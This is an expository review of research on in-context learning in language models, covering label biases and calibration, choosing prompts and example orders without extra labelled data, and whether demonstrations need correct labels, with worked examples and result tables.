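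Calibration also did not fully remove the harm from a single demonstration. Zhao and colleagues report that it removed the fall in accuracy in three out of four cases, but that seems true only when comparing the calibrated score with one demonstration to the uncalibrated score with none. If both scores are calibrated, the smaller model still does worse with one demonstration on AG News, TREC and CB, and only the fall on DBPedia disappears. Either something other than a uniform preference for the repeated label contributed, or the "N/A" input did not measure all of that preference.

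Calibration could also do harm. The largest GPT-2 fell from 44.6% to 17.9% on CB without demonstrations.

### What an empty input misses

Lu and colleagues found with the largest GPT-2 that accuracy can vary a lot with the order of the examples, even after calibration. This is not surprising, because with two labels calibration can only move the cut-off between them. If one order makes the model worse at ranking good reviews above bad ones, no cut-off will fix that. Calibration may also put the cut-off in the wrong place, because the model's bias towards a label on "N/A" may differ from its bias on a real review.

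Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, showed how large that mismatch could be. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to label Twitter posts as "hate" or "neutral". When the input was a string of random English words, the model favoured neither label. When the random words came from the posts, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95. The jumbled words did not form a statement that could be hateful, so the vocabulary alone must have pushed the model towards that answer.

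They called this domain-label bias. It could also affect medical notes, whose vocabulary is associated more with illness than with health and could make a model favour "sick" for every patient. Contextual calibration cannot detect this bias using the input "N/A", which contains none of that vocabulary.

Fei and colleagues measured the bias by comparing the label probabilities for random English words with those for random words from the dataset. They added up the differences and halved the total, giving a score from 0 (no bias) to 1 (the maximum). In the Twitter example, the bias is (0.45 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.45 if random English words give exactly 0.50 for each label. Across 24 datasets, the bias was largest for detection tasks such as finding hate speech and smallest for NLI. On the datasets with the most bias, GPT-J rarely did better than random guessing, and contextual calibration often made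 its performance worse.

Their own method, domain-context calibration, replaces "N/A" with random words from the dataset's unlabelled texts. It averages the model's label probabilities over 20 such strings, each as long as an average input, and divides by that average as before. The table gives the average scores on three datasets of Twitter posts with high domain-label bias, covering hate, irony and offensive language. The scores are macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight. A model that gives every post the same label scores 33 if the two classes are equally common.

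| Model | Demonstrations | No correction | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0 | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J | 8 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 0 | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 8 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |

Without demonstrations, both models scored about as badly with contextual calibration as if they had given every post the same label. Larger versions of GPT-3 did no better than smaller ones on these tasks until Fei and colleagues applied their correction. These datasets had the most domain-label bias, and the correction brought smaller gains where that bias was low.

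Calibrating GPT-J with "N/A" left the model slightly biased towards "positive" on three sentiment datasets, and repeating "N/A" several times made the bias worse. Random English words did not have this effect. Although "N/A" looks empty to a person, it may carry associations for a model because it appears in particular kinds of text.

Changing the label words also reduced the bias. With "favor" and "against", or just "X" and "Y", the vocabulary of the posts no longer pushed GPT-J strongly towards one answer, and its uncorrected score improved. But after domain-context calibration, the original pair, "neutral" and "hate", gave the best results. The words that caused the bias also helped the model do the task, presumably because it had learned what sort of text goes with "hate".

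Both kinds of calibration assume that a model should have no preference when the input is uninformative. That suits test sets with roughly equal classes. If only one post in twenty were hateful, a preference for "neutral" on an empty input would be reasonable, and removing it could cause the model to label many neutral posts as hateful. The gains on balanced test sets may therefore overstate how much calibration would help in ordinary use.

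### Several wordings for one answer

A model can also undervalue the right answer because the probability is divided among several ways of saying the same thing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with "whirlpool bath" and "puddle" among the options. A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which expresses much the same idea as "whirlpool bath" but isn't an option. That leaves little probability for "whirlpool bath", so the model can choose "puddle" instead.

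To correct for this, they score each option by how much the question raises its probability. They divide the option's probability after the question by its probability after a short generic phrase, such as "the answer is:". Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0004 after the question and 0.00001 after the generic phrase, while "puddle" has probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0005. "Puddle" is more probable after the question, but the method picks "whirlpool bath" because the question makes it 40 times as likely and "puddle" only twice as likely.

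Holtzman and colleagues' method resembles contextual calibration, which also divides an answer's probability by the probability the model would give it without the actual question. Unlike contextual calibration, their method works when every question has its own set of options. They compared the two without demonstrations on five classification datasets and two sizes of GPT-3, and their method did better in nine of the ten comparisons.

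Correcting for the preference for common wording raised the full-sized GPT-3's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice elementary science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. On an easier set of science questions, the correction lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that many of the right answers in the easier set are stock phrases, so a preference for common wording helps there.

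Higher scores don't prove that competition between wordings was the cause, because dividing by a generic probability also corrects for common token bias. To test their explanation, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA. In the original version, the model might have to choose whether "The bar closed because" continues with "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". In the reversed version, the model reads "It was crowded so" or "It was 3 AM so", and the researcher compares how likely each makes "the bar closed". This version scores only one wording, so it has no other wording to compete with.

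The paper found that raw probability and its own method gave identical scores on the reversed questions, and concluded that competition was the main cause of the earlier difference. But the scores had to be identical, because both options in a reversed question lead to the same words, and dividing by the probability of those words cannot change which option ranks higher.

A better test is to compare raw probability's scores on the reversed and original questions. It scored higher on the reversed questions with four of the eight models, the same with one and lower with three. With the full-sized GPT-3, its score fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while their method had reached 89.2% on the original questions. The reversed sentences may be less natural, which could hide an improvement. Even so, these results only weakly support competition as the main cause, especially in the largest model.

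Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition from other wordings could change a model's answer. The probability not assigned to any listed option is the most that other wordings could have taken. If it is smaller than the gap between the top two options, giving all of it to the runner-up would not change the answer.

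If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remaining 0.10 could raise "puddle" only to 0.45, so "whirlpool bath" would still be the answer. In the earlier film-review example, "Positive" had 0.30, "Negative" had 0.10, and other words had 0.60. Competition could have changed that answer, because the gap between the labels was only 0.20. But it may not have, since much of the 0.60 might be on words unrelated to either label.

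Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on three sets of multiple-choice questions and found that competition could affect far fewer answers when the prompt included demonstrations and listed the options. For instruction-tuned models, which have had further training on many tasks phrased as instructions, two demonstrations with the options listed limited the share of answers that competition could have affected to at most 5%.

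Listing the answer options in the prompt did not always improve accuracy. With the list, the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 put far more of its probability on the options but chose the right one less often. A list mainly shows a model which words are acceptable, and the model still has to identify the correct one. The instruction-tuned models FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003 did benefit from the list, but dividing each option's probability by its probability in a generic context generally lowered their accuracy.

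### Biases in later models

Training models to follow instructions did not remove every bias. Fei and colleagues also tested text-davinci-002, a 2022 OpenAI model trained this way, on their three Twitter datasets. It scored 58.5 without correction, 57.3 with contextual calibration and 71.9 with domain-context calibration. Adding an instruction explaining the task to the prompt raised the uncorrected score to 64.1, but contextual calibration then reduced it to 56.7. A correction designed for the original GPT-3 could make a later model worse, so it would be unwise to apply one to a new model without testing it.

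The 2026 results from Gao and Gao suggest that some small open models no longer have a strong recency bias on average. No one appears to have published measurements of all three biases, or of contextual calibration, in the leading models of 2026. Calibration would also be harder to apply to a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reasoning usually settles the answer before the model writes the label word, so the probability of that word no longer shows how close the decision was.

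## Could a good prompt be chosen without extra labelled data?

If accuracy depends on the prompt, researchers can raise it by trying many prompts and keeping the best. Finding the best one usually takes far more labelled examples than the prompt contains. A paper might then report a result "with five examples" even though researchers used a thousand to choose the prompt.

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, argued that a result is not few-shot if the prompt was chosen using extra labelled data. In what they call true few-shot learning, researchers have only the few labelled examples and must also use them to choose the template and every other setting. If a prompt contains five examples but was chosen using a thousand more, those thousand could also have been used to train a model, so the fair comparison is with a model fine-tuned on all 1,005.

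By this standard, the GPT-3 paper's results were not truly few-shot, because Brown and colleagues tried different phrasings and numbers of demonstrations to improve accuracy on labelled validation data. Some "zero-shot" results have the same problem. The developers of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, tuned its prompts and label names on the 1.28 million training examples of ImageNet, a dataset of labelled pictures. They reported that tuning the prompts alone added 5% to its accuracy.

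The objection would matter less if five examples were enough to find a good prompt, so Perez and colleagues tested two standard ways of choosing one.

### Cross-validation and description length

In cross-validation, the model gets four of the five examples as demonstrations and predicts the answer to the fifth. This is repeated until each example has been predicted once, and the template with the best average score is chosen. Counting correct answers would allow only six possible scores and produce many ties, so Perez and colleagues scored each template by the log of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

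Minimum description length uses the same five examples in sequence. The model predicts the first answer with no demonstrations, the second with one, and so on up to the fifth with four. The score is

description length = −Σ log₂ p(correct answer | the examples before it),

and the template with the lowest total wins. Suppose that the model gives the five correct labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. The total is 1 + 1 + 0.32 + 0.32 + 0.15 = 2.8 bits, which is how much information someone with the same model and inputs would need to reconstruct the labels. Guessing evenly between two labels would take 5 bits. The reasoning is that a template that compresses the labels well has captured something about the task and should work on new cases too.

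Perez and colleagues tried both methods on LAMA, a test of factual knowledge, with nine models from 82 million to 175 billion parameters. LAMA covers 41 types of fact, such as birthplaces, and they had about 12 templates for each. They averaged every score over all 120 orders of the five examples so that order would not affect the comparison.

Both methods did slightly better than picking a template at random. The chosen templates were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best and closed only 20–40% of the gap between the average template and the best. With the full-sized GPT-3, cross-validation found the best template 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick.

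Cross-validation was also an unreliable way to choose a template. For most model sizes up to 6.7 billion parameters, its choice beat the average template only about 56% of the time. There was a 27% chance of losing about 13% in accuracy, and with the full-sized GPT-3 there was a 5% chance of losing 40%. Choosing among three or four templates for RTE, CB and a test of word meanings was no easier.

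The gap of 5 to 7 points may be somewhat overstated, because Perez and colleagues appear to have picked the best template for each type of fact using the same 120 test items they scored it on. The best of 12 scores is partly luck, so the template would probably do a little worse on new items. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the templates that did best with one model also did fairly well with models of similar size. The best orders of examples did not carry over in this way.

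Perez and colleagues found the same difficulty with ADAPET, a prompt-based fine-tuning method that had the best few-shot results on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. Its developers had used labelled validation data to decide what fraction of words to hide from the model during training and when to stop. When Perez and colleagues made both decisions using only the 32 training examples, performance was 2–10% lower across the eight tasks than with the best settings.

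| How the ADAPET settings were chosen | Average SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|
| Worst of 16 combinations | 69.4 |
| Average of 16 combinations | 73.9 |
| Description length | 73.4 |
| Cross-validation | 73.0 |
| Best of 16 combinations | 77.2 |

Both methods did slightly worse than a random choice would on average. ADAPET's published score of 77.3 was higher than those of two earlier methods, iPET (76.8) and PET (74.1), but without the validation data ADAPET scored lower than both. That comparison may be unfair to ADAPET because iPET and PET kept their published scores, and Perez and colleagues doubted that anyone had designed such sophisticated methods without looking at validation results.

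### Why a few examples are not enough

A score measured on a few examples is too imprecise to rank prompts. If a prompt gets a proportion p of n examples right, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured and true accuracy) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 80% on 16 examples, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/16) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

Suppose one prompt has a true accuracy of 80% and another 70%. On 16 examples, the worse prompt would score at least as well about a third of the time, assuming the two make their mistakes independently. With a dozen candidates, there is a good chance that a mediocre one scores well by luck. Reducing the standard error of the better prompt's measured accuracy to 2 points would take 400 labelled examples, which is no longer a few-shot setting.

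Log probabilities provide more information per example than counts of correct answers, but evidently not enough. Perez and colleagues tried up to 40 examples with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters and saw no consistent improvement. Even with 40 examples, the standard error for an accuracy of 80% is about 6 points. Running the models more times on the same examples did not help much either.

They also tried to avoid bad choices by penalising templates whose scores varied a lot. With the full-sized GPT-3, the chosen template then beat the average one 51% of the time, compared with 50% without the penalty.

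A shortage of labelled examples cannot fully explain why it was hard to choose good settings for ADAPET. On one task, choosing better-than-average settings took more than 2,000 labelled examples. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, even 9,000 were not enough, although the standard error with that many is less than half a point. Unlike few-shot prompting, fine-tuning can give a noticeably different model when repeated with the same settings, and Perez and colleagues suggest that this was the problem.

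### Letting the model write the test items

Lu and colleagues found a way to choose the order of the demonstrations without more labelled data. Most bad orders made the model give nearly every input the same label, a fault one can detect using only unlabelled inputs.

They got the inputs from the model itself. A language model given four labelled film reviews will write a fifth in the same format, so they had the model continue the prompt in each of the 24 orders and pooled the resulting texts into a "probing set". The model also wrote a label for each text, but they discarded the labels because they could be wrong. They then ran every order on every text in the set, scored the orders, and kept the best four.

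Their more successful score, global entropy or GlobalE, measures how evenly the predictions are spread across the labels. If p(v) is the share of probes that get label v, then

GlobalE = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v).

With ten probes and two labels, an order scores 1 bit, the maximum, if the model labels five probes positive and five negative. A nine-to-one split scores 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits, and giving all ten the same label scores 0.

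Their other score, local entropy (LocalE), applies the same formula to the model's probabilities for each probe separately and takes the average. If the model gives one label 99% on every probe, LocalE is 0.08 bits; at 70%, it is 0.88 bits. Lu and colleagues preferred prompts with higher LocalE, reasoning that a model that is highly confident on every probe is probably not distinguishing between the classes.

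They report an average relative gain of 13% for GlobalE and 9.6% for LocalE. A relative gain of 13% would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 68%. The table shows average accuracy over their eleven tasks, calculated from their results for each task.

| Model (parameters) | All orders | Chosen by GlobalE | Best four orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | 51.9 | 56.8 | 62.8 |
| GPT-2 (0.3 billion) | 50.7 | 59.5 | 68.3 |
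| GPT-2 (0.8 billion) | 57.5 | 67.0 | 72.2 |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | 61.8 | 69.4 | 74.6 |
| GPT-3 (2.7 billion) | 62.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 80.6 | 81.7 | 84.2 |

For the 0.8-billion-parameter GPT-2, GlobalE closed about two thirds of the gap between an average order and the best four. The full-sized GPT-3 gained only about one point, nearly all of it from Subj and CB, the two tasks on which order had mattered most. The relative gain averages about 11% over all six models, or 13% if the largest model is left out.

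Lu and colleagues also compared their method with splitting the four demonstrations in half and using one half to test the orders. On SST-2, the split raised the 0.8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1%, while GlobalE raised it to 84.8%. The split worked poorly because accuracy on two examples can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

GlobalE measures how varied a prompt's predicted labels are, without checking whether they are correct. On a task with two labels, a prompt that got every probe wrong could score the maximum of one bit, and so could one that guessed at random. The method works to the extent that bad example orders fail by repeating one label.

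GlobalE also assumes that the classes are balanced, which was true of eight of the eleven datasets. If one post in twenty is hateful, an order that identifies exactly those posts scores 0.29 bits, and GlobalE would rank it below an order that labels half of all posts hateful. Strictly, the assumption applies to the probes rather than the real data. A model that has read two positive and two negative examples might well write equal numbers of each, but *Fairness-guided Few-shot Prompting for Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that this is hard to ensure.

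### Later methods without labels

The model does not need to generate inputs if unlabelled ones are available. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, used 500 real inputs per dataset to choose among 20 templates. They picked the template with the highest mutual information between input and answer, meaning that its answers depend most on the input. They calculated this as the entropy of the model's average prediction minus the average entropy of its individual predictions.

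The subtracted term is LocalE, so Sorensen and colleagues wanted it low where Lu and colleagues wanted it high. Three hypothetical prompts, each run on ten probes, show where the two approaches differ:

| Probability of "Positive" | GlobalE | LocalE | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five probes, 0.1 for five | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 for five probes, 0.4 for five | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
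| 0.99 for all ten | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |

The prompt that makes the model always answer "Positive" ranks last on all three scores. The other two prompts tie on GlobalE, but the hesitant one ranks higher on LocalE and the decisive one ranks higher on mutual information. Mutual information seems the better guide here, since a prompt that produces confident answers scores low on it only when the model gives every input the same answer.

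With the full-sized GPT-3, the chosen templates got 90% of the way from average accuracy to the best, and the method picked the best template on three of eight datasets. This is far better than the 20–40% that Perez and colleagues got with five labelled examples, although the tasks and templates were different. The method worked less well with smaller models, and it could not help where every template's accuracy was close to chance. It also favours templates that give balanced answers, because with two labels a template can score the maximum of one bit only if it splits the inputs evenly between them.

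Xu, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Example Ordering Guided by Label Distributions*, tested how much the assumption of balance matters. They chose among orders of eight demonstrations for thirteen datasets, using 256 real, unlabelled inputs in place of generated probes. Their own method looks for an order whose average prediction matches the true proportions of the labels. These are their results for two models with 13 billion parameters:

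| Model | Datasets | Random order | GlobalE | Matching true proportions | Best orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | Balanced | 80.9 | 80.4 | 84.2 | 84.6 |
| OPT-13B | Imbalanced | 52.7 | 53.8 | 57.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | Balanced | 83.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| LLaMA-13B | Imbalanced | 59.8 | 62.4 | 64.2 | 66.7 |

Xu and colleagues expected that GlobalE might hurt performance on imbalanced datasets, but on average it helped slightly. An example order that leads the model to spread its answers too evenly may still be better than one that leads it to give almost every input the same label. Using the true label proportions helped more, but Xu and colleagues calculated these from the labels of the 256 inputs, so the method was not label-free in this test. In practice, someone would have to estimate the proportions.

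Ma and colleagues needed no inputs beyond the candidate demonstrations. They built the prompt one demonstration at a time, adding whichever one made the model spread its predicted probabilities most evenly across the labels when given "N/A" as input, and stopped when no addition made them more even. On TREC, this raised the accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, from 47.9% to 66.8%. On SST-2 it lowered BLOOM's accuracy from 92.7% to 91.2%, and on a test of whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, it lowered LLaMA-7B's from 60.4% to 36.4%. Fei and colleagues found with contextual calibration that even predictions on an input with no content do not guarantee even predictions on real inputs.

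*True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* (Schick and Schütze, 2021), a response to Perez and colleagues, avoids choosing a single prompt by combining several. Its method, PET, fine-tunes a separate model for each template, uses the models' combined predictions to label a set of unlabelled texts, and trains a final classifier on those labels. With 10 or 100 labelled examples and 23 templates, the final classifier beat the best single template on three datasets. It did almost as well with four templates, and adding templates made of random words barely reduced its performance.

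PET also came close to non-expert humans on seven of the eleven tasks in RAFT, a benchmark with no labelled development or test data for tuning. This is good evidence that true few-shot learning can work with prompt-based fine-tuning, but it does not show that it works with few-shot prompting. Part of the gain came from the unlabelled texts, since PET beat ordinary fine-tuning even with a single template.

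More recent methods have a language model judge the outputs. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) runs two prompts on the same task, has a judge model pick the better output, and writes new variants of the prompts that win most often. It found better prompts than other label-free methods on a set of hard reasoning tasks and a question-answering dataset. In *PrefPO* (2026), the judge applies written criteria and explains its choice, and a second model uses the explanation to rewrite the losing prompt. These methods can handle open-ended answers, which have no label proportions to compare. But they depend on the judge, which may rate a fluent wrong answer above a correct one that is badly written.

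Choosing a prompt with labelled data can still be unreliable. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) describes overfitting as common when people optimise prompts on little data, meaning that the chosen prompt works better on those examples than on new ones. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed when the evaluation conditions did, especially with few test items.

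That study had some success with choosing the prompt with the highest pessimistic estimate of its score. If one prompt scores 80% with a standard error of 10 points and another scores 76% with an error of 3, subtracting one standard error leaves 70% and 73%, so the second is chosen. The rule helped where scores varied a lot. Perez and colleagues had tried a similar penalty, which made no real difference, but they had only five examples from which to estimate the variation.

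### Reporting results over several prompts

A researcher who cannot reliably pick the best prompt can still report honestly how well a model does with an ordinary one. Perez and colleagues recommended that papers list every prompt considered, explain how the final one was chosen, and count all labelled examples that influenced any decision. They also recommended running the final test only once if possible.

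Later proposals make the variation between prompts part of the result. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) lists several from 2024 and 2025, including reporting the worst, average and best performance over paraphrases, efficiently estimating the spread of scores across many templates, and working out how many prompts are needed for a stable estimate. The average suits someone who will write one sensible prompt and keep it, while the worst case matters more for a product whose users all phrase their questions differently.

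Some evaluations now average scores over several prompts, including *TREAT* (2025), which tests models on programming tasks. When the task was to find security flaws in code, Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked ten places lower with one prompt than with another, so a leaderboard based on a single prompt could have been misleading. On some other tasks, the rankings hardly changed.

Reporting a single prompt still seems to be normal. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) observes that standard benchmarks treat accuracy on one fixed wording as a reliable measure, and no one appears to have counted how many papers report more than one. Averaging over prompts also doesn't settle other choices, such as how to score the generated text. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested 15 open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with five versions of each prompt, and found that the scoring method could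 change conclusions about the models' reliability.

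## Did the examples need correct labels?

Researchers looking for better prompts mostly assumed that the demonstrations should have correct labels. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced those labels with random ones and found that the models did almost as well. This was surprising because ordinary training on random labels would teach a model nothing useful. They concluded that correct labels are not required. They added that if learning a task means learning which inputs go with which labels, then models do not learn new tasks from a prompt.

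Later experiments found large exceptions. With random labels, some models did no better than guessing on tasks they could do with correct labels. When every label was wrong, some of the largest models learned to give the wrong answers.

### Gold labels and random labels

Min and colleagues compared prompts with no demonstrations, with 16 demonstrations and their correct labels (gold labels), and with the same 16 inputs but labels drawn at random from the allowed set. They used 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice. Their six models ranged from GPT-2 Large, with 0.77 billion parameters, to the full-sized GPT-3. One, MetaICL, was GPT-2 Large trained further on many tasks written as few-shot prompts.

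The researchers read each model's answers in two ways, which is why the paper counts twelve models. In the direct method, they compare the probabilities the model gives to the label words after reading the input, as in the earlier film-review example. In the channel method, they put each label before its input and compare how probable the new input is after each label. If a model gives the review "Amazing" a probability of 0.002 after "Positive" and 0.0005 after "Negative", the review counts as positive. Because the model doesn't choose between label words, a general preference for one of them should matter less.

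Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points of macro-F1 in classification and 1.7 points of accuracy in multiple choice. Models had usually scored much higher with correctly labeled demonstrations than with no demonstrations, and most of that gain remained when the labels were random. The loss was also small when Min and colleagues used handwritten templates for each dataset.

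MetaICL was the least affected, so they suggested that training on few-shot prompts encourages a model to ignore how inputs and labels are paired. The paper's main text puts MetaICL's loss at under one point, although an appendix gives 1.9 points for classification with the channel method. They also varied the number of demonstrations and found that the loss mostly stayed between 0.8 and 1.6 points. But in classification they tested this only with MetaICL, so the result is weak evidence about models without such training.

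The evidence for large models was thin too. Because of limited resources, Min and colleagues tested GPT-3 on only six datasets, three of each kind, with three sets of demonstrations instead of five. Some smaller models classified poorly even with gold labels. Using the direct method, GPT-2, GPT-J and a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta were not significantly better than guessing on many datasets, so incorrect labels could not lower their accuracy much there.

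### Why random labels are a weak test

In a task with two classes, about half of the random labels are correct. A model could take every label into account and still fall back on what it learned in training, because the correct and incorrect labels would roughly cancel out.

Suppose a model considers only two possibilities, that "Positive" goes with favourable reviews or with unfavourable ones. It starts with odds of a million to one in favour of the first. Each correctly labelled demonstration multiplies those odds by 9, and each wrongly labelled one divides them by 9. If eight of 16 random labels are right, the odds are still a million to one. If only six are right, they are about 150 to one, which still favours the usual meaning. But if all 16 are wrong, the odds become nearly two billion to one against it.

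Random labels would hardly change this model's answers, even though it uses every label. Testing with random labels therefore cannot distinguish it from a model that ignores labels, but testing with all the labels wrong can.

Min and colleagues tested wrong labels with MetaICL and GPT-J on nine of their datasets. In multiple choice, MetaICL kept all of its gain from demonstrations and GPT-J kept 97%. This may be because each question has its own options, so a wrong answer to one question provides little evidence about the next. In classification, MetaICL kept 92% of its gain, while GPT-J lost nearly 10 points but still did better than without demonstrations.

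Even random labels lowered performance on some datasets by much more than the average. On Financial PhraseBank, a set of positive, negative and neutral sentences from financial news, GPT-J scored nearly 14 points lower with random labels than with correct ones.

### Two measures of the effect of labels

In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) argued that averaging over many datasets had hidden how much labels could matter. They repeated the experiment on 17 classification datasets with GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters. They mainly used the direct method and measured accuracy. (Some papers, including Min and colleagues', cite this work as Kim et al.)

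Their first measure, label-correctness sensitivity, is the slope of a straight line fitted to a model's accuracy as the share of correct labels changes:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of demonstrations with correct labels).

A sensitivity (β₁) of 0.3 means that accuracy falls by 0.3 points for each additional percentage point of labels that are wrong, or by 30 points when all of them are. Sensitivity averaged 0.309 in the paper's own setup and ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 across individual datasets.

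The other measure, the ground-truth label effect ratio, compares the loss from random labels with the gain from demonstrations:

effect ratio = (gold − random) / (gold − none).

Here "gold", "random" and "none" are the accuracies with gold labels, random labels and no demonstrations. If these are 80%, 74% and 60%, the ratio is (80 − 74) / (80 − 60) = 0.3, so 30% of the gain depended on correct labels. Yoo and colleagues set ratios below 0 to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1. If random labels reduced accuracy to 50%, the raw ratio would be 1.5, but the reported ratio would be 1. This would hide that demonstrations with random labels were worse than no demonstrations.

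This did happen to GPT-J on SST-2. The table shows average accuracy on SST-2 and on detecting hate speech in posts from a white-supremacist forum. To shuffle the labels, Yoo and colleagues redistributed the correct labels among the same inputs, so each label appeared as often as before.

| Demonstrations | SST-2, GPT-J | SST-2, GPT-NeoX | Hate speech, GPT-J | Hate speech, GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
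| None | 75.5 | 74.5 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| Gold labels | 90.3 | 88.3 | 80.5 | 85.0 |
| Shuffled labels | 64.0 | 84.3 | 87.7 | 89.5 |
| Random labels | 53.6 | 84.9 | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| All labels wrong | 49.4 | 70.7 | 14.0 | 13.2 |

On SST-2, random labels lowered GPT-NeoX's accuracy by only about three points, much as Min and colleagues would have predicted, but left GPT-J barely better than guessing. The estimate for GPT-NeoX is imprecise, because its accuracy with random labels had a standard deviation of 11 points over the five sets of demonstrations. Even so, the contrast shows how much the importance of correct labels can depend on the model.

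### How much of the loss came from label counts

The reply's most striking example was hate speech. For GPT-J, the paper's introduction reports a gap of up to 80 points between gold labels and entirely wrong ones, although the averages in its table differ by about 66. Much of this gap probably has little to do with whether the model learned which posts are hateful.

About nine in ten test posts belong to one class, and GPT-J's 89.5% without demonstrations is the score it would get by giving every post that label. Most gold labels in the prompt are therefore that label too. Making them all wrong replaces the common label with rarer ones, and the model's bias towards labels that are frequent in the prompt then favours the wrong answers. Shuffling the labels changes which posts they are paired with but not how often each label appears, and it did not hurt GPT-J's performance on this dataset.

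The two measures also give conflicting results on this dataset. Sensitivity was at its highest, but GPT-J's effect ratio is (80.5 − 64.0) / (80.5 − 89.5) = −1.8, which counts as 0. The ratio is only informative when demonstrations help.

Label counts also seem to explain much of the average loss. In the published GPT-J results, one dataset's row duplicates another's. Across the other 16 datasets, average accuracy was 62.2% with gold labels, 56.7% with shuffled labels and 43.5% with random labels. Random labels therefore lowered accuracy by 18.7 points, compared with only 5.5 for shuffled labels.

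That comparison probably understates how much the pairing matters, because shuffling leaves many labels correct when one class is common. If 14 of 16 demonstrations have the same label, shuffling can make at most four labels wrong. On SST-2, where the classes are roughly equal, shuffling lowered GPT-J's score by 26 points.

Yoo and colleagues checked this by using equal numbers of each label in prompts for several datasets with unequal classes. Sensitivity to label correctness was lower but still averaged 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J. Because most of these datasets have two classes, making every label wrong leaves the label counts equal, so the pairing of inputs with labels must have mattered.

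Min and colleagues had also seen that label proportions mattered. With the channel method, random labels lowered GPT-J's classification performance by 5.0 points when each label was equally likely, but by only 3.5 points when the labels were drawn in their true proportions.

### Why the two papers disagreed

On some of the datasets where labels made no difference, the models could not do the task. When asked whether two medical questions meant the same thing, GPT-J scored 50.9% with gold labels and 50.4% with random labels. Guessing would give about 50%. Yoo and colleagues found that a sensitivity below 0.1 generally went with accuracy close to guessing. Min and colleagues included the medical dataset and others like it in their average, which would have made the drop in accuracy from random labels look smaller.

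The channel method, contextual calibration and templates that described the task in more detail also made models less sensitive to labels. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the channel method depends more on what a model learned in training because the method scores a longer piece of text. Min and colleagues had used this method when they varied the share of correct labels in classification, so their result probably showed less sensitivity than the direct method would have.

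The choice of metric explains less. In the same GPT-J results, random labels lower macro-F1, the metric Min and colleagues used, by about 13 points on average. That is less than the 18.7-point drop in accuracy but still far more than 2.6 points.

In a later version of their paper, Min and colleagues acknowledged that wrong labels could substantially reduce performance. They pointed out that *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* had estimated the effect of random labels from results with wrong ones. But that paper's full results also include tests with labels actually drawn at random, and the losses are still large.

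Sensitivity to label correctness generally rose between GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, then stayed roughly level up to the full-sized GPT-3. This result is rough because Yoo and colleagues ran GPT-3 only once, on six datasets.

### Larger models and flipped labels

Flipping every label in a sentiment task creates a new task, in which a favourable review is "Negative" and an unfavourable one is "Positive". A model that learns this task will get most test items wrong when researchers score it by the usual labels. Accuracy well below 50% therefore shows that the model has followed the flipped labels, while accuracy near 50% may mean that it is answering at random or giving every item the same answer.

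*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested this by flipping a growing share of the demonstration labels given to models from OpenAI and Google. The tests used six two-class datasets, with 16 demonstrations per class and 100 test items per dataset.

When every label in the examples was flipped, the average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have lowered it to 9.7%, so the actual drop was about 84% of a full reversal. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. Even the full-sized GPT-3 fell only to about chance, and smaller models in other families often stayed above chance.

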